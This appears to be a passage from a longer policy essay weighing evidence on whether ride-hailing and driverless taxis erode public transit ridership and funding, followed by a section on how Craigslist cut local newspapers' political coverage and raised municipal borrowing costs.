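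The best evidence from outside the United States is *Uber versus Trains?* (Gonzalez-Navarro, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025), which used Uber's trip records to study 650 new rail stations in 55 cities and 35 countries. After a station opened, Uber trips starting or ending within 100 meters of it rose by 48 percent and became shorter, as one would expect if people were taking Uber to the train. Uber trips 300 to 700 meters from the station fell by about 2 percent. People who lived or worked within 500 meters took 6 to 10 percent fewer Uber trips near the station, but partly offset this by taking more elsewhere in the city.

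Both effects are real, and they occur within a few hundred meters of each other. However, the study measures how new trains affect Uber, while premise 3 depends on how Uber affects trains and buses. The researchers plan to use their model of travel choices to estimate what would happen to transit if Uber left a city, but their December 2025 draft does not include the result. The data cover only the six months after each opening, and the main analysis leaves out buses and trams.

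### Why the results conflict

Hall's 2026 review describes a meta-analysis by Cairncross and colleagues, which combines the results of earlier studies. Their estimates of ride-hailing's effect on transit ridership range from −38.9 percent to +146 percent and average close to zero. It is hard to believe that ride-hailing more than doubled transit ridership anywhere, so part of this range must come from weak data or methods. But several of the disagreements between the studies have identifiable causes.

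The effect depends partly on the kind of transit. *Examining the Heterogeneous Impact of Ride-Hailing Services on Public Transit Use* (Babar and Burtch, 2020) compared places by the date ride-hailing arrived and found that bus use fell while commuter rail use rose. *How Ride-Sharing Disrupted Public Transit* (Becker, 2021), an interview with Babar, gives the average changes as −1.3 percent for city buses and almost +3 percent for commuter rail. The difference is probably because a car is a cheap substitute for a bus trip of two or three miles, while replacing a long train journey costs far more and the passenger may need a car only to reach the station. A study that combines buses and trains can therefore find a rise, a fall or no change, depending on the mix.

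The period studied also matters. Hall, Palsson and Price's data stop in 2015, just before ride-hailing in New York grew tenfold. The National Academies study runs to 2018, and bus ridership fell most steeply after 2014. Competition between the companies may also have changed the effect. *Estimating the Impact of Ride-Hailing App Company Entry on Public Transportation Use* (Nelson and Sadowsky, 2019) reports that transit use in the largest American urban areas rose when the first company, usually Uber, arrived, and that the gain disappeared after the second arrived. Nelson and Sadowsky suspect that competition lowered prices until taking a car the whole way became more attractive than combining a car and a train. If so, a large fall in the price of driverless taxis would hurt transit. But the gain could also have disappeared because people had had more time to get used to ride-hailing by the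 time the second company arrived.

Ride-hailing is hard to measure because the companies keep their data private. In 16 metropolitan areas where Uber did share figures, the correlation between Google searches and the number of drivers was 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), but the correlation between changes in searches and changes in drivers was only 0.29. Difference-in-differences relies on changes, so searches are a much rougher guide than the 0.95 correlation suggests.

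The method can also go wrong when companies enter cities at different times. Suppose ride-hailing reduces ridership by 2 percent a year wherever it operates, and it arrives in City A in 2012 and City B in 2014. During 2014 ridership falls by 2 percent in both cities, so anyone using A as the comparison for B would conclude that ride-hailing had no effect. Hall, whose 2018 paper used this kind of design, now says that newer methods could change what economists think they know about ride-hailing. Tulane University's *Is Uber killing public transportation?* reports that a researcher named Pan found an 8.8 percent decline in bus rides with difference-in-differences and a smaller but still significant decline with another method.

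Results that both sides share are more useful than a count of the studies on each side, partly because the same people wrote several of them. Erhardt worked on both the 2019 study and the later national one, and Hall worked on the 2018 study, the review and the study of new stations. Even in the 2018 study, the best-known evidence that Uber helps transit, large agencies lost passengers. Buses in large American cities probably lost riders to ride-hailing, and a loss of around 10 percent by 2018 is plausible, though it could be a good deal smaller. For rail, the evidence doesn't support a general conclusion.

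Most estimates of ride-hailing's effect on transit ridership end by 2018. Newer data may not help much, because the pandemic sharply reduced ridership and left more people working from home. In the National Academies model, each additional percentage point of workers at home reduces transit ridership by about 0.8 percent. Studies of the years since 2020 therefore have to separate the effect of ride-hailing from a much larger shock.

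### How much of the decline was due to ride-hailing

Between 2012 and 2018, American bus ridership fell by about 15 percent. The National Academies team estimated how much each cause contributed, grouping metropolitan areas by how much they spent each year on running transit. The table shows percentage changes in bus ridership, which may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Cause | Over $300 million | $30–300 million | Under $30 million |
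|---|---|---|---|
| More service | +2.6 | +4.9 | +4.0 |
| Population, jobs and density | +1.4 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Fares | −0.3 | −0.3 | −4.0 |
| Cheaper gasoline | −3.4 | −3.8 | −3.9 |
| Incomes, car ownership and home working | −1.7 | −1.8 | −1.5 |
| Ride-hailing | −10.2 | −11.8 | −9.8 |
| Shared bikes and electric scooters | −2.7 | −2.1 | −0.8 |
| Unexplained | +0.1 | −2.4 | +0.4 |
| **Observed change** | **−14.4** | **−15.8** | **−14.6** |

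Ride-hailing is the largest single cause of the decline in each group, accounting for 49 to 59 percent of all the losses the model identifies. Its contribution equals between two-thirds and three-quarters of the observed decline, but that share overstates its importance because growth in service and population offset some of the losses from other causes.

These shares depend on the model used to estimate them. If Hall, Palsson and Price's ridership-weighted estimate still held in 2018, ride-hailing would explain almost none of the decline. For buses, the National Academies figure is probably closer to the truth, because the San Francisco study found a similar number with much better data on where the cars went. But San Francisco had ride-hailing earlier than other cities, and a 10 percent loss there by 2015 doesn't prove that a small city with few Uber drivers lost as much by 2018.

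### Fewer riders but more buses

American agencies generally did not cut service in response to these losses. Between 2012 and 2018, bus miles rose by 4 percent in the areas that spent the most on transit, 12 percent in the middle group and 9 percent in those that spent the least. Streetsblog's *The Real Reason Buses Were Losing Riders Even Before COVID-19* (2020), reporting on a Georgia Tech study, adds that buses came more often, even though federal transit funding fell in three of the five years studied. By 2018 bus ridership was at its lowest since 1965.

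None of these studies identifies an agency that closed or cut its network because ride-hailing had taken its passengers. Some agencies did reduce service in these years, and averages can hide a few bad cases. A few cities paid for Uber rides to supplement or replace weak bus routes, but in those cases officials chose to provide the service in another way. Babar's largest estimate for a single area was a loss of nearly 8 percent of bus ridership around Las Vegas, or almost $5 million a year in projected revenue. The revenue figure assumes the agency would keep running as many buses as before.

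In the National Academies model, a 1 percent cut in bus miles reduces ridership by 0.45 percent. This allows a rough estimate of how bad a spiral of service cuts and lost passengers might have been. Suppose ride-hailing takes 10 percent of an agency's passengers and the agency cuts service by the same proportion. It then loses about another 4.5 percent of its passengers, cuts service again, loses about 2 percent more, and so on. The total loss settles at around 17 percent, which is a serious decline but one the bus service survives.

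The calculation uses the same passenger response however bad the service gets, so it can't produce the sudden collapse in the earlier worked example. Passengers might tolerate a bus every 12 minutes instead of every 10 but give up on one that comes once an hour. The 0.45 figure also comes from a period when most agencies were adding service. Cuts may drive passengers away at a different rate than new service attracts them, and people who buy a car after a cut may not return at that rate either. So the estimate is more useful for a moderate loss of passengers than for the much larger one that cheap driverless taxis could cause.

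Hall, Palsson and Price's results also provide evidence about the spiral. Their main equation holds the amount of service constant, so it would not count any further loss of passengers if Uber had caused agencies to cut routes. When they left out the controls, the results were similar, so there is no sign of a large additional loss from service cuts, at least up to 2015.

For buses, the first half of premise 3 has decent support, since a cheaper private ride probably did attract a noticeable share of passengers. The second half, that the service then fails, had not happened by 2018. Six years is a short time for a bus system to close, and the invented line took more than 30. But a spiral would normally begin with service cuts, and most agencies were expanding service, which they could do because fares were not their only income.

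Agencies ran more bus miles in 2018 than in 2012 but had fewer passengers, so they carried roughly 18 to 25 percent fewer people per mile. Each trip therefore needed more public money, and the service depended more on taxpayers who no longer used it.

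## Whether driverless taxis remove the reason for public transit

Driverless taxis have no drivers to pay, so they test premises 1 and 2 better than Uber and Lyft did. Those premises are that an institution exists to share a cost and that automation removes that cost. Transit passengers share at least four costs: the driver's wage, the vehicle, its energy and the road space. Automation removes only the wage, and it can do so for buses as well as taxis.

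### Which shared costs automation removes

Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a taxi driver costs $30 an hour and makes two trips an hour, which adds $15 to the cost of each trip. A bus driver costs $60 an hour, including breaks and benefits, and serves 30 passengers an hour, which adds $2 per passenger. Removing both drivers narrows the cost gap between a taxi ride and a bus ride by $13. The table also includes $10 an hour for the car and $90 an hour for the bus's other costs.

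| | With drivers | Without drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a taxi trip | $20 | $5 |
| Cost per bus passenger, at 30 an hour | $5 | $3 |
| Difference | $15 | $2 |
| Passengers an hour a bus needs to match the taxi's cost | 7.5 | 18 |

A bus costs about the same to run whether it is full or empty, so it is cheaper than taxis only on routes that are busy enough. With drivers, a bus that picks up 10 people an hour is cheaper than sending each of them a taxi. Without drivers, the taxis are cheaper until the bus carries 18 people an hour. In a sparse area where a taxi makes only one trip an hour, the bus becomes cheaper at about 4 people an hour with drivers and about 9 without. Automation therefore removes the financial case for buses on quiet routes but not on busy ones.

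These numbers leave out some of a driverless taxi company's costs, including staff to clean and charge the cars and to help them when they get stuck. Waymo, which runs the largest American service, had remote staff step in 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 times per 100 rides (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The table also sets the price of road space at zero, as most cities do.

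### Fares and trips so far

Removing the driver has not yet made taxis cheap. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, simulated more than 94,000 ride requests in the San Francisco Bay Area between late November 2025 and New Year's Day. Traders Union's *Robotaxi vs Uber* gives the averages as $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft. A city bus cost $2.85. The gap between the taxi fare and the bus fare was about $2 wider for Waymo than for Uber, although removing the driver should have narrowed it by $13.

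Waymo's fares are a poor guide to what its rides cost to provide, because the company can charge whatever passengers will pay, and many of them seem to like riding without a driver. Tesla's fares are a poor guide too, for the opposite reason. Its rides in San Francisco averaged $8.17, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026), but each car still had an employee on board to monitor it. Tesla was still paying the wage that automation is supposed to remove, and presumably charged half the price to attract customers.

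Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there. By then it operated in 13 American metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). The California total is about 51,000 rides a day. At 1.4 passengers a ride, Waymo carried about 71,000 people a day in the state, roughly half as many as Uber and Lyft carried daily within San Francisco alone in 2015.

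Published estimates of how driverless taxis have affected transit ridership are hard to find, and an effect would be hard to detect at their current scale. Ride-hailing probably reduced bus ridership in San Francisco by roughly 8 to 11 percent, and even that took researchers years to establish. Some of Waymo's passengers must also have switched from Uber rather than from buses. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) cites data from the company Gridwise showing that human drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, though the timing doesn't prove that Waymo was the cause.

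### The case for obsolescence

The argument that driverless taxis will make transit obsolete is about where prices are heading, so today's fares don't refute it. It is most persuasive in the suburbs, where a bus comes every half hour, stops a long walk from most houses and carries a handful of people at public expense. By the figures in the table, a bus with 6 passengers an hour costs $25 per passenger with a driver and $15 without one. A driverless taxi would take each of them door to door for $5, so the city could save money by paying for their taxi rides instead.

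In *The "Waymo Will Make Transit Obsolete" Argument*, Jarrett Walker (2026) replied to a version of that argument circulating online. Walker is a transit consultant, so he has a professional interest in buses, but he takes the argument seriously and thinks it appeals to many people because it matches what they see from their front doors. His main objection is that dense cities have a fixed amount of street, and a car takes up just as much of it without a driver. If everyone in such a city travels by car, he writes, "nobody moves". He extends the point to long suburban journeys, since low-density suburbs often have clear streets but jammed freeways.

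The data from California support him. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, used the figures that Waymo has to report to the state regulator, covering almost 14 million trips from August 2023 to December 2025. The cars had a passenger aboard for only 53.6 percent of the 86 million miles they drove. They spent the rest waiting for a request, repositioning or driving to a pick-up. (Some articles attribute figures like these to San Francisco, but the public totals are for the whole state.)

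The share of Waymo's miles driven without a passenger had been falling, but Hubbard found that it rose from 41.1 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47.9 percent in the third. Total mileage rose 18 percent while the number of rides fell 3 percent. Waymo's cars drove about 3.9 empty miles for every ride, up from 2.8 at the end of 2025.

A Waymo averages 1.4 passengers a ride and is occupied for 52 percent of its miles, so it carries an average of about 0.73 people for each mile it drives. A car driven to work by one person carries 1. A commuter who switches from driving alone to taking a Waymo therefore adds to traffic, and one who switches from a bus adds much more. If 20 buses an hour carry 40 people each along a street, moving those 800 people by Waymo would take around 1,100 cars an hour, while a single lane with traffic lights might let through only 800 cars.

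Human-driven ride-hailing is no better. More than 40 percent of its miles were empty in an earlier study that Abdelhalim cites. He told Streetsblog San Francisco's *Why, Robot* that Uber drivers start work from their own homes, so they are scattered around the city, while driverless taxis set out from a depot. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026) reports that Waymo's San Francisco fleet has relied mainly on one depot, in the southeast of its service area. More depots should therefore reduce empty miles. Hubbard also suggests that the latest rise may come from the fleet growing ahead of demand, or from cars preparing to serve new areas, in which case it could be temporary.

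But empty miles are the smaller part of the problem. Even if Waymo eliminated them all, it would need 29 cars to carry the 40 people on one bus.

### Road space without a price

Walker's argument establishes that a dense city needs shared vehicles, but the city may still lose them, because scarce road space can speed up transit's decline as easily as prevent it. A passenger who chooses a taxi does not pay for the delay she causes to everyone behind her, including bus passengers. A bus stuck in traffic makes fewer runs an hour for the same money, so its route becomes either less frequent or more expensive, which gives more of its passengers a reason to take a taxi.

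A city can stop this by giving buses their own lanes or by charging cars for the space they use. New York began charging drivers to enter the busiest part of Manhattan in January 2025. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) compares bus and subway ridership afterwards with a projection of ridership without the charge. Transit use rose substantially, while total travel fell by less, so people most likely switched to transit more than they stayed at home. The comparison ends in April 2025, less than four months after the charge began, and depends on the accuracy of the projection, but it is still decent evidence that charging for road space moves people back into shared vehicles.

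The charge falls lightly on taxis, though. Drivers of private cars pay $9 a day at busy times, while Uber passengers pay $1.50 a trip. A surcharge that small would not make much difference to someone choosing between a bus and a much cheaper driverless taxi. San Francisco has instead loosened its restrictions. In 2025 it allowed Waymo onto Market Street, its main thoroughfare, which it had earlier closed to private cars. The City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie welcomes autonomous vehicles to Market Street* presents this as a way to revive downtown. Transit advocates objected that more cars would slow the buses and streetcars that run along the street.

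Simulations support Walker's argument more strongly for big cities than for small ones. The International Transport Forum, a research body linked to the OECD, modelled Lisbon in *Urban Mobility System Upgrade* (2015). When driverless taxis carried several strangers at once and the metro kept running, they replaced about nine in ten cars, and total car travel rose by only about 6 percent. When they carried one party at a time and the metro closed, car travel nearly doubled. Waymo's average of 1.4 passengers a ride suggests that travelling without strangers is more popular. However, in the same report, the Forum considered it conceivable that a shared driverless fleet could replace conventional transit in small and medium-sized cities.

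### What households did with a chauffeur

The Lisbon model assumed that people would keep making the same trips. Mustapha Harb and his colleagues at the University of California doubted this and tested it by giving households a human driver as a stand-in for a self-driving car.

In a pilot, Harb and colleagues (2018, *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*) gave 13 people in the Bay Area 60 hours of free chauffeur service in one week. The researchers tracked each person's travel that week, the week before and the week after. With the chauffeur, their vehicles' mileage rose by 83 percent. People went out more in the evening, made longer trips and sent the chauffeur on errands without them.

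*Glimpse of the Future* (2022) reported a larger version with 43 households around Sacramento. Vehicle miles rose by about 60 percent, and trips with no household member in the car accounted for more than half of the increase. Transit trips fell by about 70 percent but walking fell by only about 10 percent, so the chauffeur mostly replaced forms of transport other than walking.

There are good reasons not to apply the 70 percent fall in transit trips to Waymo, although it is far larger than any in the ride-hailing studies. The chauffeur was free, the households had him for a week or two, and some probably saved up errands. Most people in Sacramento already drive, so the fall was from a small number of transit trips. Most importantly, the experiment imitated a self-driving car that a family owns. Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous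 Travel Choices* (2026) warns that people often conflate owned cars with hired fleets, although the two are likely to affect congestion quite differently. A taxi passenger pays for every trip and has a reason to skip some, while an owner who has already bought the car pays little more than the electricity.

So the experiments are best read as a warning about privately owned driverless cars, which hardly anyone has yet. If families come to own them, transit could lose more passengers to these cars than to taxis, and the roads would fill with cars sent on errands.

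### Where Walker's reply is weaker

Walker's other objections are true for now but less likely to last. He points out that driverless taxis operate only in certain cities and still have difficulty driving in winter. Two weeks before he wrote, Waymo had opened in Denver, which gets plenty of snow. A September launch does not prove that the cars can cope in January, but companies are clearly working on winter driving, as Walker says.

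He also doubts that driverless taxis will become affordable for people on low incomes. He cites an estimate by Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, that a Tesla robotaxi in New York might charge 66 cents a mile, compared with 34 cents for transit. But bus passengers usually pay a flat fare, so a taxi at that price could still be cheaper for short trips. Waymo's average ride in California is 4.25 miles, which would cost $2.81 at 66 cents a mile, while a San Francisco bus fare is $2.85. For two people travelling together, the taxi would cost about half as much as the bus. Walker is right that nobody knows when or whether fares will fall that far, and a company that drives nearly one empty mile for each paid one may struggle to charge so little. But at 66 cents a mile, taxis could take many of the short trips that help pay for long ones under a flat fare.

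His reply is weakest for low-density areas. He says their streets have "manageable traffic", so the argument from space applies there mainly to freeways, which a two-mile ride to the supermarket does not use. Their buses also carry too few riders to be cheap. The part of the obsolescence argument about these areas is correct, because in a suburb of houses with driveways the driver's wage was the main cost worth sharing, and automation removes it.

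Many Americans also have little public transit for driverless taxis to replace. About 45 percent have little or no access to adequate public transport, according to Streetsblog San Francisco's *AVs can do more* (2026), an opinion piece that criticises the industry for ignoring them. Walker thinks small towns and rural areas will get driverless taxis last, because companies want the steady demand of a city. The worst outcome would be for driverless taxis to replace useful buses but never reach the people who are stranded without transit. A town can avoid this by paying for the rides itself, and a few have tried.

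### Towns that pay for app rides

In 2017, Innisfil, a town of about 37,000 people north of Toronto, had no buses and was deciding whether to introduce them. It expected one bus to cost about C$270,000 a year and two to cost C$610,000. The council subsidised Uber instead. Residents paid C$3 to C$5 to reach places such as the town hall or the nearest commuter train station, and got C$5 off other trips.

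The service became expensive because people liked it. The town spent about C$150,000 in the rest of 2017 and about C$640,000 in 2018, more than the two buses would have cost. In 2019 it raised the fares by a dollar, cut the discount to C$4 and limited most residents to 30 trips a month.

The buses would probably have served far fewer people, since one or two vehicles cannot cover a spread-out town, so Innisfil may have got better value than it appears from the totals. But the town pays another subsidy for each additional Uber passenger, whereas a half-empty bus can carry 20 more passengers at almost no extra cost and collect 20 more fares. This is the reverse of the Mohring effect, and it gives a council a reason to discourage passengers, for example by capping trips, which would make little sense for a bus.

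Arlington, Texas, a city of nearly 400,000, came closer to replacing public transit. Its voters had repeatedly turned down taxes for a transit system, and it had only one commuter bus route. In December 2017 it closed that route and hired the company Via to run shared vans that passengers book by app, at first for a flat $3 a ride. The vans reached much more of the city than the bus had, and in 2021 Arlington extended them to the whole city. They use less road space than taxis because strangers share them, but on-demand vans rarely pick up more than about five passengers an hour, so the driver's wage per passenger stays high.

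Both places show that a city can do without buses and still provide public transport, which counts against premise 5 as well as premise 3. They are also the sort of places where driverless vehicles would help most. At $5 a trip instead of $20, Innisfil could have paid for its 2018 service several times over, and Arlington has tested driverless shuttles in its van service since 2021. Neither place shows what would happen in a city with crowded buses.

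A town that relies on one driverless taxi contractor and has no buses of its own is at greater risk from an outage, because it has nothing else to send if the taxis stall. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, a substation fire on December 20, 2025 cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. Electric trains also stop in a power cut, but a stalled train does not block the road for buses.

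### Driverless buses and transit rewards

Transit agencies can use automation too. Vancouver's SkyTrain has run without drivers since 1985. Without drivers to pay, an operator can run short trains every few minutes for little more than the cost of running long ones every ten. In the worked example of the bus line, cutting the cost of a bus-hour by 40 percent allowed the line to survive competition from the taxis.

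Street buses have been slower to automate. From May 2023 to February 2025, Stagecoach ran full-sized automated buses between Fife and Edinburgh in Scotland. Each carried a safety driver and a second employee to look after passengers, so automation doubled the staff. Stagecoach ended the service because too few people used it. The trial is weak evidence of what automated buses will eventually cost, but it shows a problem of timing. If taxis lose their drivers ten years before buses do, transit will face a cheaper competitor long before its own costs fall. An agency may also want to keep someone on board to help passengers in wheelchairs and deal with trouble, and unions will want a say in any other job cuts.

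Waymo says it wants to work with transit. In September 2026 it announced a Bay Area programme that gives riders $2.85 back, the price of a San Francisco bus fare, if they take a Waymo and public transit within two hours of each other. It is also leasing 40 parking spaces at stations on Caltrain, the commuter railway south of the city, so that cars can wait for passengers. *Advocates Skeptical About Waymo's 'Transit Rewards' Program* (Rudick, 2026) reports reactions from transit advocates. Adina Levin of the group Seamless Bay Area thought such rides could help outside the central cities, where buses are rare, and described taking an Uber for the last two miles of a train journey. Cyrus Hall, another advocate, suspected that Waymo wanted to give local politicians an excuse not to improve transit.

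Driverless taxis could plausibly bring passengers to commuter rail, as ride-hailing may have done. The reward is weak evidence of this, because it is credit towards another Waymo ride, equivalent to a discount of about 14 percent on a $20 taxi ride, and people who already take the train can collect it without changing how they travel. Caltrain plans to check whether the scheme improves connections to its stations, and its findings should be more informative than the announcement.

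### Voters who expect transit to disappear

Cyrus Hall's suspicion suggests how transit could dissolve before driverless taxis take many passengers. A rail line takes a decade to plan and build and then has to be useful for decades more. If voters believe that taxis will replace it within ten years, they can reasonably refuse to pay for it. Service then gets worse, more people turn to taxis, and the forecast comes true partly because people believed it. Premise 3 would hold, but in reverse order, since transit would lose its funding before it lost its passengers.

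Opponents of transit have argued for years that driverless cars will make it obsolete. Emily Badger reported in The New York Times in 2018 that critics of large transit plans in Nashville, Detroit and Indianapolis were saying driverless cars would soon make buses and trains seem obsolete. Nashville's voters rejected a light rail plan that May by almost two to one. They had plenty of other reasons, including its cost and a scandal that had just forced out the mayor who proposed it. In 2024 they approved a smaller plan by a similar margin. The forecast about driverless cars may have contributed to the six-year delay in new services.

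The Bay Area provided a much larger test in November 2026, when it voted on new transit taxes more than three years after Waymo began full-time commercial service in San Francisco. Transit agencies were short of money because many office workers had stayed at home since the pandemic and temporary government aid was running out. *Voters Approve New Muni Tax* (Maxwell, 2026) lists the cuts they had threatened to make without new taxes. BART had considered closing up to 15 stations, cutting service hours by 70 percent and ending evening trains. Muni, which runs San Francisco's buses and light rail, might have dropped up to 20 routes, stopped service at 9 pm and laid off as many as 2,100 people. Caltrain might have closed a third of its stations.

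Voters faced two tax measures. Measure RTM set a 14-year sales tax of 1 percent in San Francisco and half a percent in four neighbouring counties, to raise about $980 million a year. Proposition H added a tax on San Francisco property to raise an estimated $177 million a year for Muni. KQED's *Death Spiral Averted* (2026) reports early results in which 61.6 percent had voted for Measure RTM and 72.5 percent for Proposition H. BART's general manager then said the cuts would not happen, according to Rasmus's *BART General Manager* (2026).

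People who ride in Waymos, or at least share the road with them, voted by a wide margin to keep paying for trains and buses. The opponents Maxwell quotes argued that the agencies were exaggerating the cuts and had not done enough to save money, and they did not mention driverless cars. Rudick (2026) reports in *San Francisco's Transit Advocate Army Celebrates Massive Victory* that the regional tax also won a majority in each of the five counties. Much of their territory is the kind of suburb where the case that driverless taxis make transit obsolete is strongest. If suburban voters had concluded that they no longer needed transit, a tax to fund it should have struggled there.

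Many of these voters were presumably not voting for the sake of their own trips. According to the ballot text reproduced by the League of Women Voters, the measure was meant to preserve transit "for everyone, including workers, students, seniors, and persons with disabilities". That is close to a list of transit's side functions, and the voters' support is an exception to the earlier worry that people will not pay for benefits that go to others. Businesses paid for much of the campaign, and like the property owners and unions that defended streetcars against jitneys, they had reasons beyond their own travel.

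Results elsewhere were similar. *Bay Area transit election wins reflect national support for transit funding* (Chinn, 2026) cites the American Public Transportation Association's count, in which voters approved 22 of 27 transit measures that November. The association lobbies for transit, and campaigners tend to put a tax on the ballot when they expect to win, so a high success rate is normal and does not measure opinion in places that never held a vote. It also does not measure support in state legislatures or Congress, which can cut transit without a public vote.

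The Bay Area result also depended on citizens having proposed the tax by petition. California requires only a simple majority for special taxes proposed this way, but a two-thirds majority for those that local governments put on the ballot. With 61.6 percent of the vote, the regional tax would have failed under the stricter rule, and BART would have been planning which stations to close even though most voters wanted the trains. The tax lasts 14 years, so the region will probably have to vote again around 2040, when a driverless ride may cost much less than $20.

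## What is lost besides the task: the case of local newspapers

Bay Area voters could save their trains because the agencies had published a list of planned cuts and citizens had put a tax on the ballot. Readers of American local newspapers never had that choice. When classified advertising moved to free websites in the 2000s, newspapers lost much of the money that had paid for political reporting, and their managers decided privately what to cut. Economists have since measured some of the consequences, so newspapers are a good test of premises 4 and 5, that an institution also performs side functions and that nothing else takes them over.

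### How small ads paid for political reporting

A classified ad is a few lines offering a job, a flat or a used car. Before the web, someone selling a car had to reach thousands of strangers to find one who wanted it, and printing and delivering a page to all of them cost far more than the sale was worth. A newspaper divided that cost among its advertisers. *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021) reports that American papers earned $49 billion from advertising in 2000 and $11 billion from selling copies. Classifieds brought in 40 percent of the advertising revenue, nearly twice what readers paid for copies.

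Advertisers did not mean to pay for political reporting. But many local papers had little competition and made large profits from advertising. Djourelova and colleagues explain that journalists got some of those profits spent on reporting on local politics, which they valued more than readers or advertisers did.

A bus that already runs for commuters can carry a blind passenger at almost no extra cost, so this side function lasts as long as the bus runs. But a newspaper has to pay its council reporter a salary every month, and if it loses its surplus, it can dismiss her and keep publishing.

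Few people will defend the reporter. Advertisers who switch to a free website lose nothing they knew they were paying for. If she exposes an overpriced contract, all taxpayers gain, whether or not they buy the paper, so hardly anyone has a reason to subscribe for that alone. Many readers may not notice that she has gone. Gregory Martin, who co-wrote the study, told Butts (2025), in *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*, that most people don't choose to follow political news. They came across it because it was "bundled together with the things that you did care about".

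### What Craigslist changed

Craigslist, a mostly free classified ads website, started in San Francisco in 1995, began expanding to other places in 2000 and covered 331 by 2008. Djourelova and colleagues used this gradual expansion to study more than 1,500 daily newspapers from 1995 to 2010, with the same before-and-after method that economists applied to Uber.

The internet was hurting newspapers in other ways at the same time, so they added a second comparison. Some papers had employed a manager just for classified ads before Craigslist arrived, a sign that they depended on them. Broadband should have hurt both kinds of paper, but Craigslist should have hurt mainly those that relied on classifieds. In simplified form, their equation is

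outcome = βP + γ(P × M) + newspaper effect + year effect + controls + error.

P is 1 once Craigslist has arrived in the paper's county, and M is 1 if the paper had a classifieds manager. The important number is γ, the additional change at papers that relied on classifieds.

Craigslist expanded first to large places with good internet connections. After controlling for population and internet access, the researchers found no relation between its arrival date and the circulation or staffing of local papers. They also checked their main results with a newer method that is better suited to staggered arrival dates.

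| Outcome | Additional change where papers relied on classifieds |
|---|---|
| Jobs listed at the paper | −14% |
| Politics editors | −24% |
| Sports and entertainment editors | No significant change |
| Articles naming the state's members of Congress and candidates | About −30% |
| Copies sold per resident | −4% |
| Split-ticket voting | −13% |
| Chance of an ideologically extreme candidate in a House general election | +7 percentage points |

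The job figures leave out many ordinary reporters because they come from an industry yearbook that lists about 21 people per paper, mostly managers and editors. The "politics" group includes anyone with "city" or "local" in their job title, so the cuts affected local news desks in general. The number of pages stayed the same.

The 30 percent estimate for the fall in political articles may be too high. In 2025, the year Djourelova and colleagues published the final version of their research, Butts reported that mentions of local congressional candidates fell by an average of 12 percent. The two figures may not cover the same newspapers, but the smaller one is safer to rely on.

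Readers then began to leave. The researchers used earlier surveys to predict who would be interested in general news and who in classifieds. The decline came from the people likely to read the news, which suggests that they left because the reporting had got worse. This downward spiral fits Hirschman's theory that the customers who care most about quality leave first. The readers who left did not replace their local paper with national papers, television, radio or news websites.

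Voters became less likely to split their ticket by supporting one party for president and another for Congress. Djourelova and colleagues think that people who know little about a local candidate fall back on the party label, and that extreme candidates benefit because fewer voters realise they are extreme. This is plausible, but the voting results are less certain than the staffing results because they are statistically weaker and rely on campaign donations to measure how extreme a candidate is. Turnout did not clearly change.

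Craigslist had no detectable effect on the number of newspapers in a county. So premise 3, that the institution fails, did not hold over these years, but a side function still shrank. Similarly, the March of Dimes continued after its aid to polio patients ended. The loss predicted from the five premises can occur without the institution dissolving if a surplus was paying for the side function.

### Newspaper closures and the cost of public borrowing

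A city that wants to build a school usually borrows the money by selling bonds. Investors demand more interest if they think the city is badly run, or if they can't tell how well it is run. *Financing dies in darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) uses this relationship to estimate what a local newspaper is worth to taxpayers. It covers bonds sold between 1999 and 2015 in counties with daily newspapers, including 204 that lost one, and tests whether interest rates were higher from three years after the closure.

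Rates on new bonds rose by 5.5 basis points (0.055 percentage points). Rates on revenue bonds, which a city repays from a particular project's income and which are easier to misuse, rose by 10.6 basis points. The study's best-known figure, a cost of $650,000 per bond issue, is based on an increase of ten basis points on an average issue of $65 million over ten years. At 5.5 basis points, the cost is about $360,000.

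The counties that lost a paper averaged about 1.3 bond issues a year, so a closure would add roughly $460,000 to the lifetime cost of each year's borrowing. A few large counties probably pull this average up. Even so, the money would pay for several local reporters, and it doesn't appear as a separate charge on taxpayers' bills.

A declining local economy could close a newspaper and also make lenders nervous. Gao and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing each county that lost a newspaper with a neighbour of similar population that had its own. Borrowing rates rose 7.3 basis points more in the county with the closure. A weak economy would also have raised rates whether a county had few newspapers or many. Instead, a closure raised rates by 10.3 basis points in counties with few newspapers and had no significant effect in counties with many, where other papers could still watch the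 government.

Their other check is less convincing. They used the arrival of Craigslist to isolate closures unrelated to the local economy, and found that these raised rates by four to six basis points. This works only if closing newspapers was the only way Craigslist affected bonds. But Djourelova and colleagues found that Craigslist also weakened political coverage at papers that stayed open, which could also worry lenders. The two studies' findings also conflict on whether Craigslist closed newspapers at all, perhaps because they cover different years and count closures differently. The result is still evidence that losing local reporting raises borrowing costs, but it can't separate the effect of closures from the effect of weaker coverage at surviving papers.

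"Closure" is also a broad term here. Of the 296 newspapers that dropped out of the data, 152 had only cut back to fewer than four days a week, and 68 had closed or been absorbed by another paper. The main results were similar when the papers that had only cut back were excluded.

After a newspaper closed, local governments hired about four more employees per 1,000 residents, which could mean waste or better services. They also made more use of a kind of early refinancing that almost always loses money, and of privately negotiated bond sales in place of competitive bids. Both are harder to defend than the hiring. Lenders also had less information, so the study cannot precisely separate the effect of worse government on the higher borrowing rate from the effect of investors' uncertainty.

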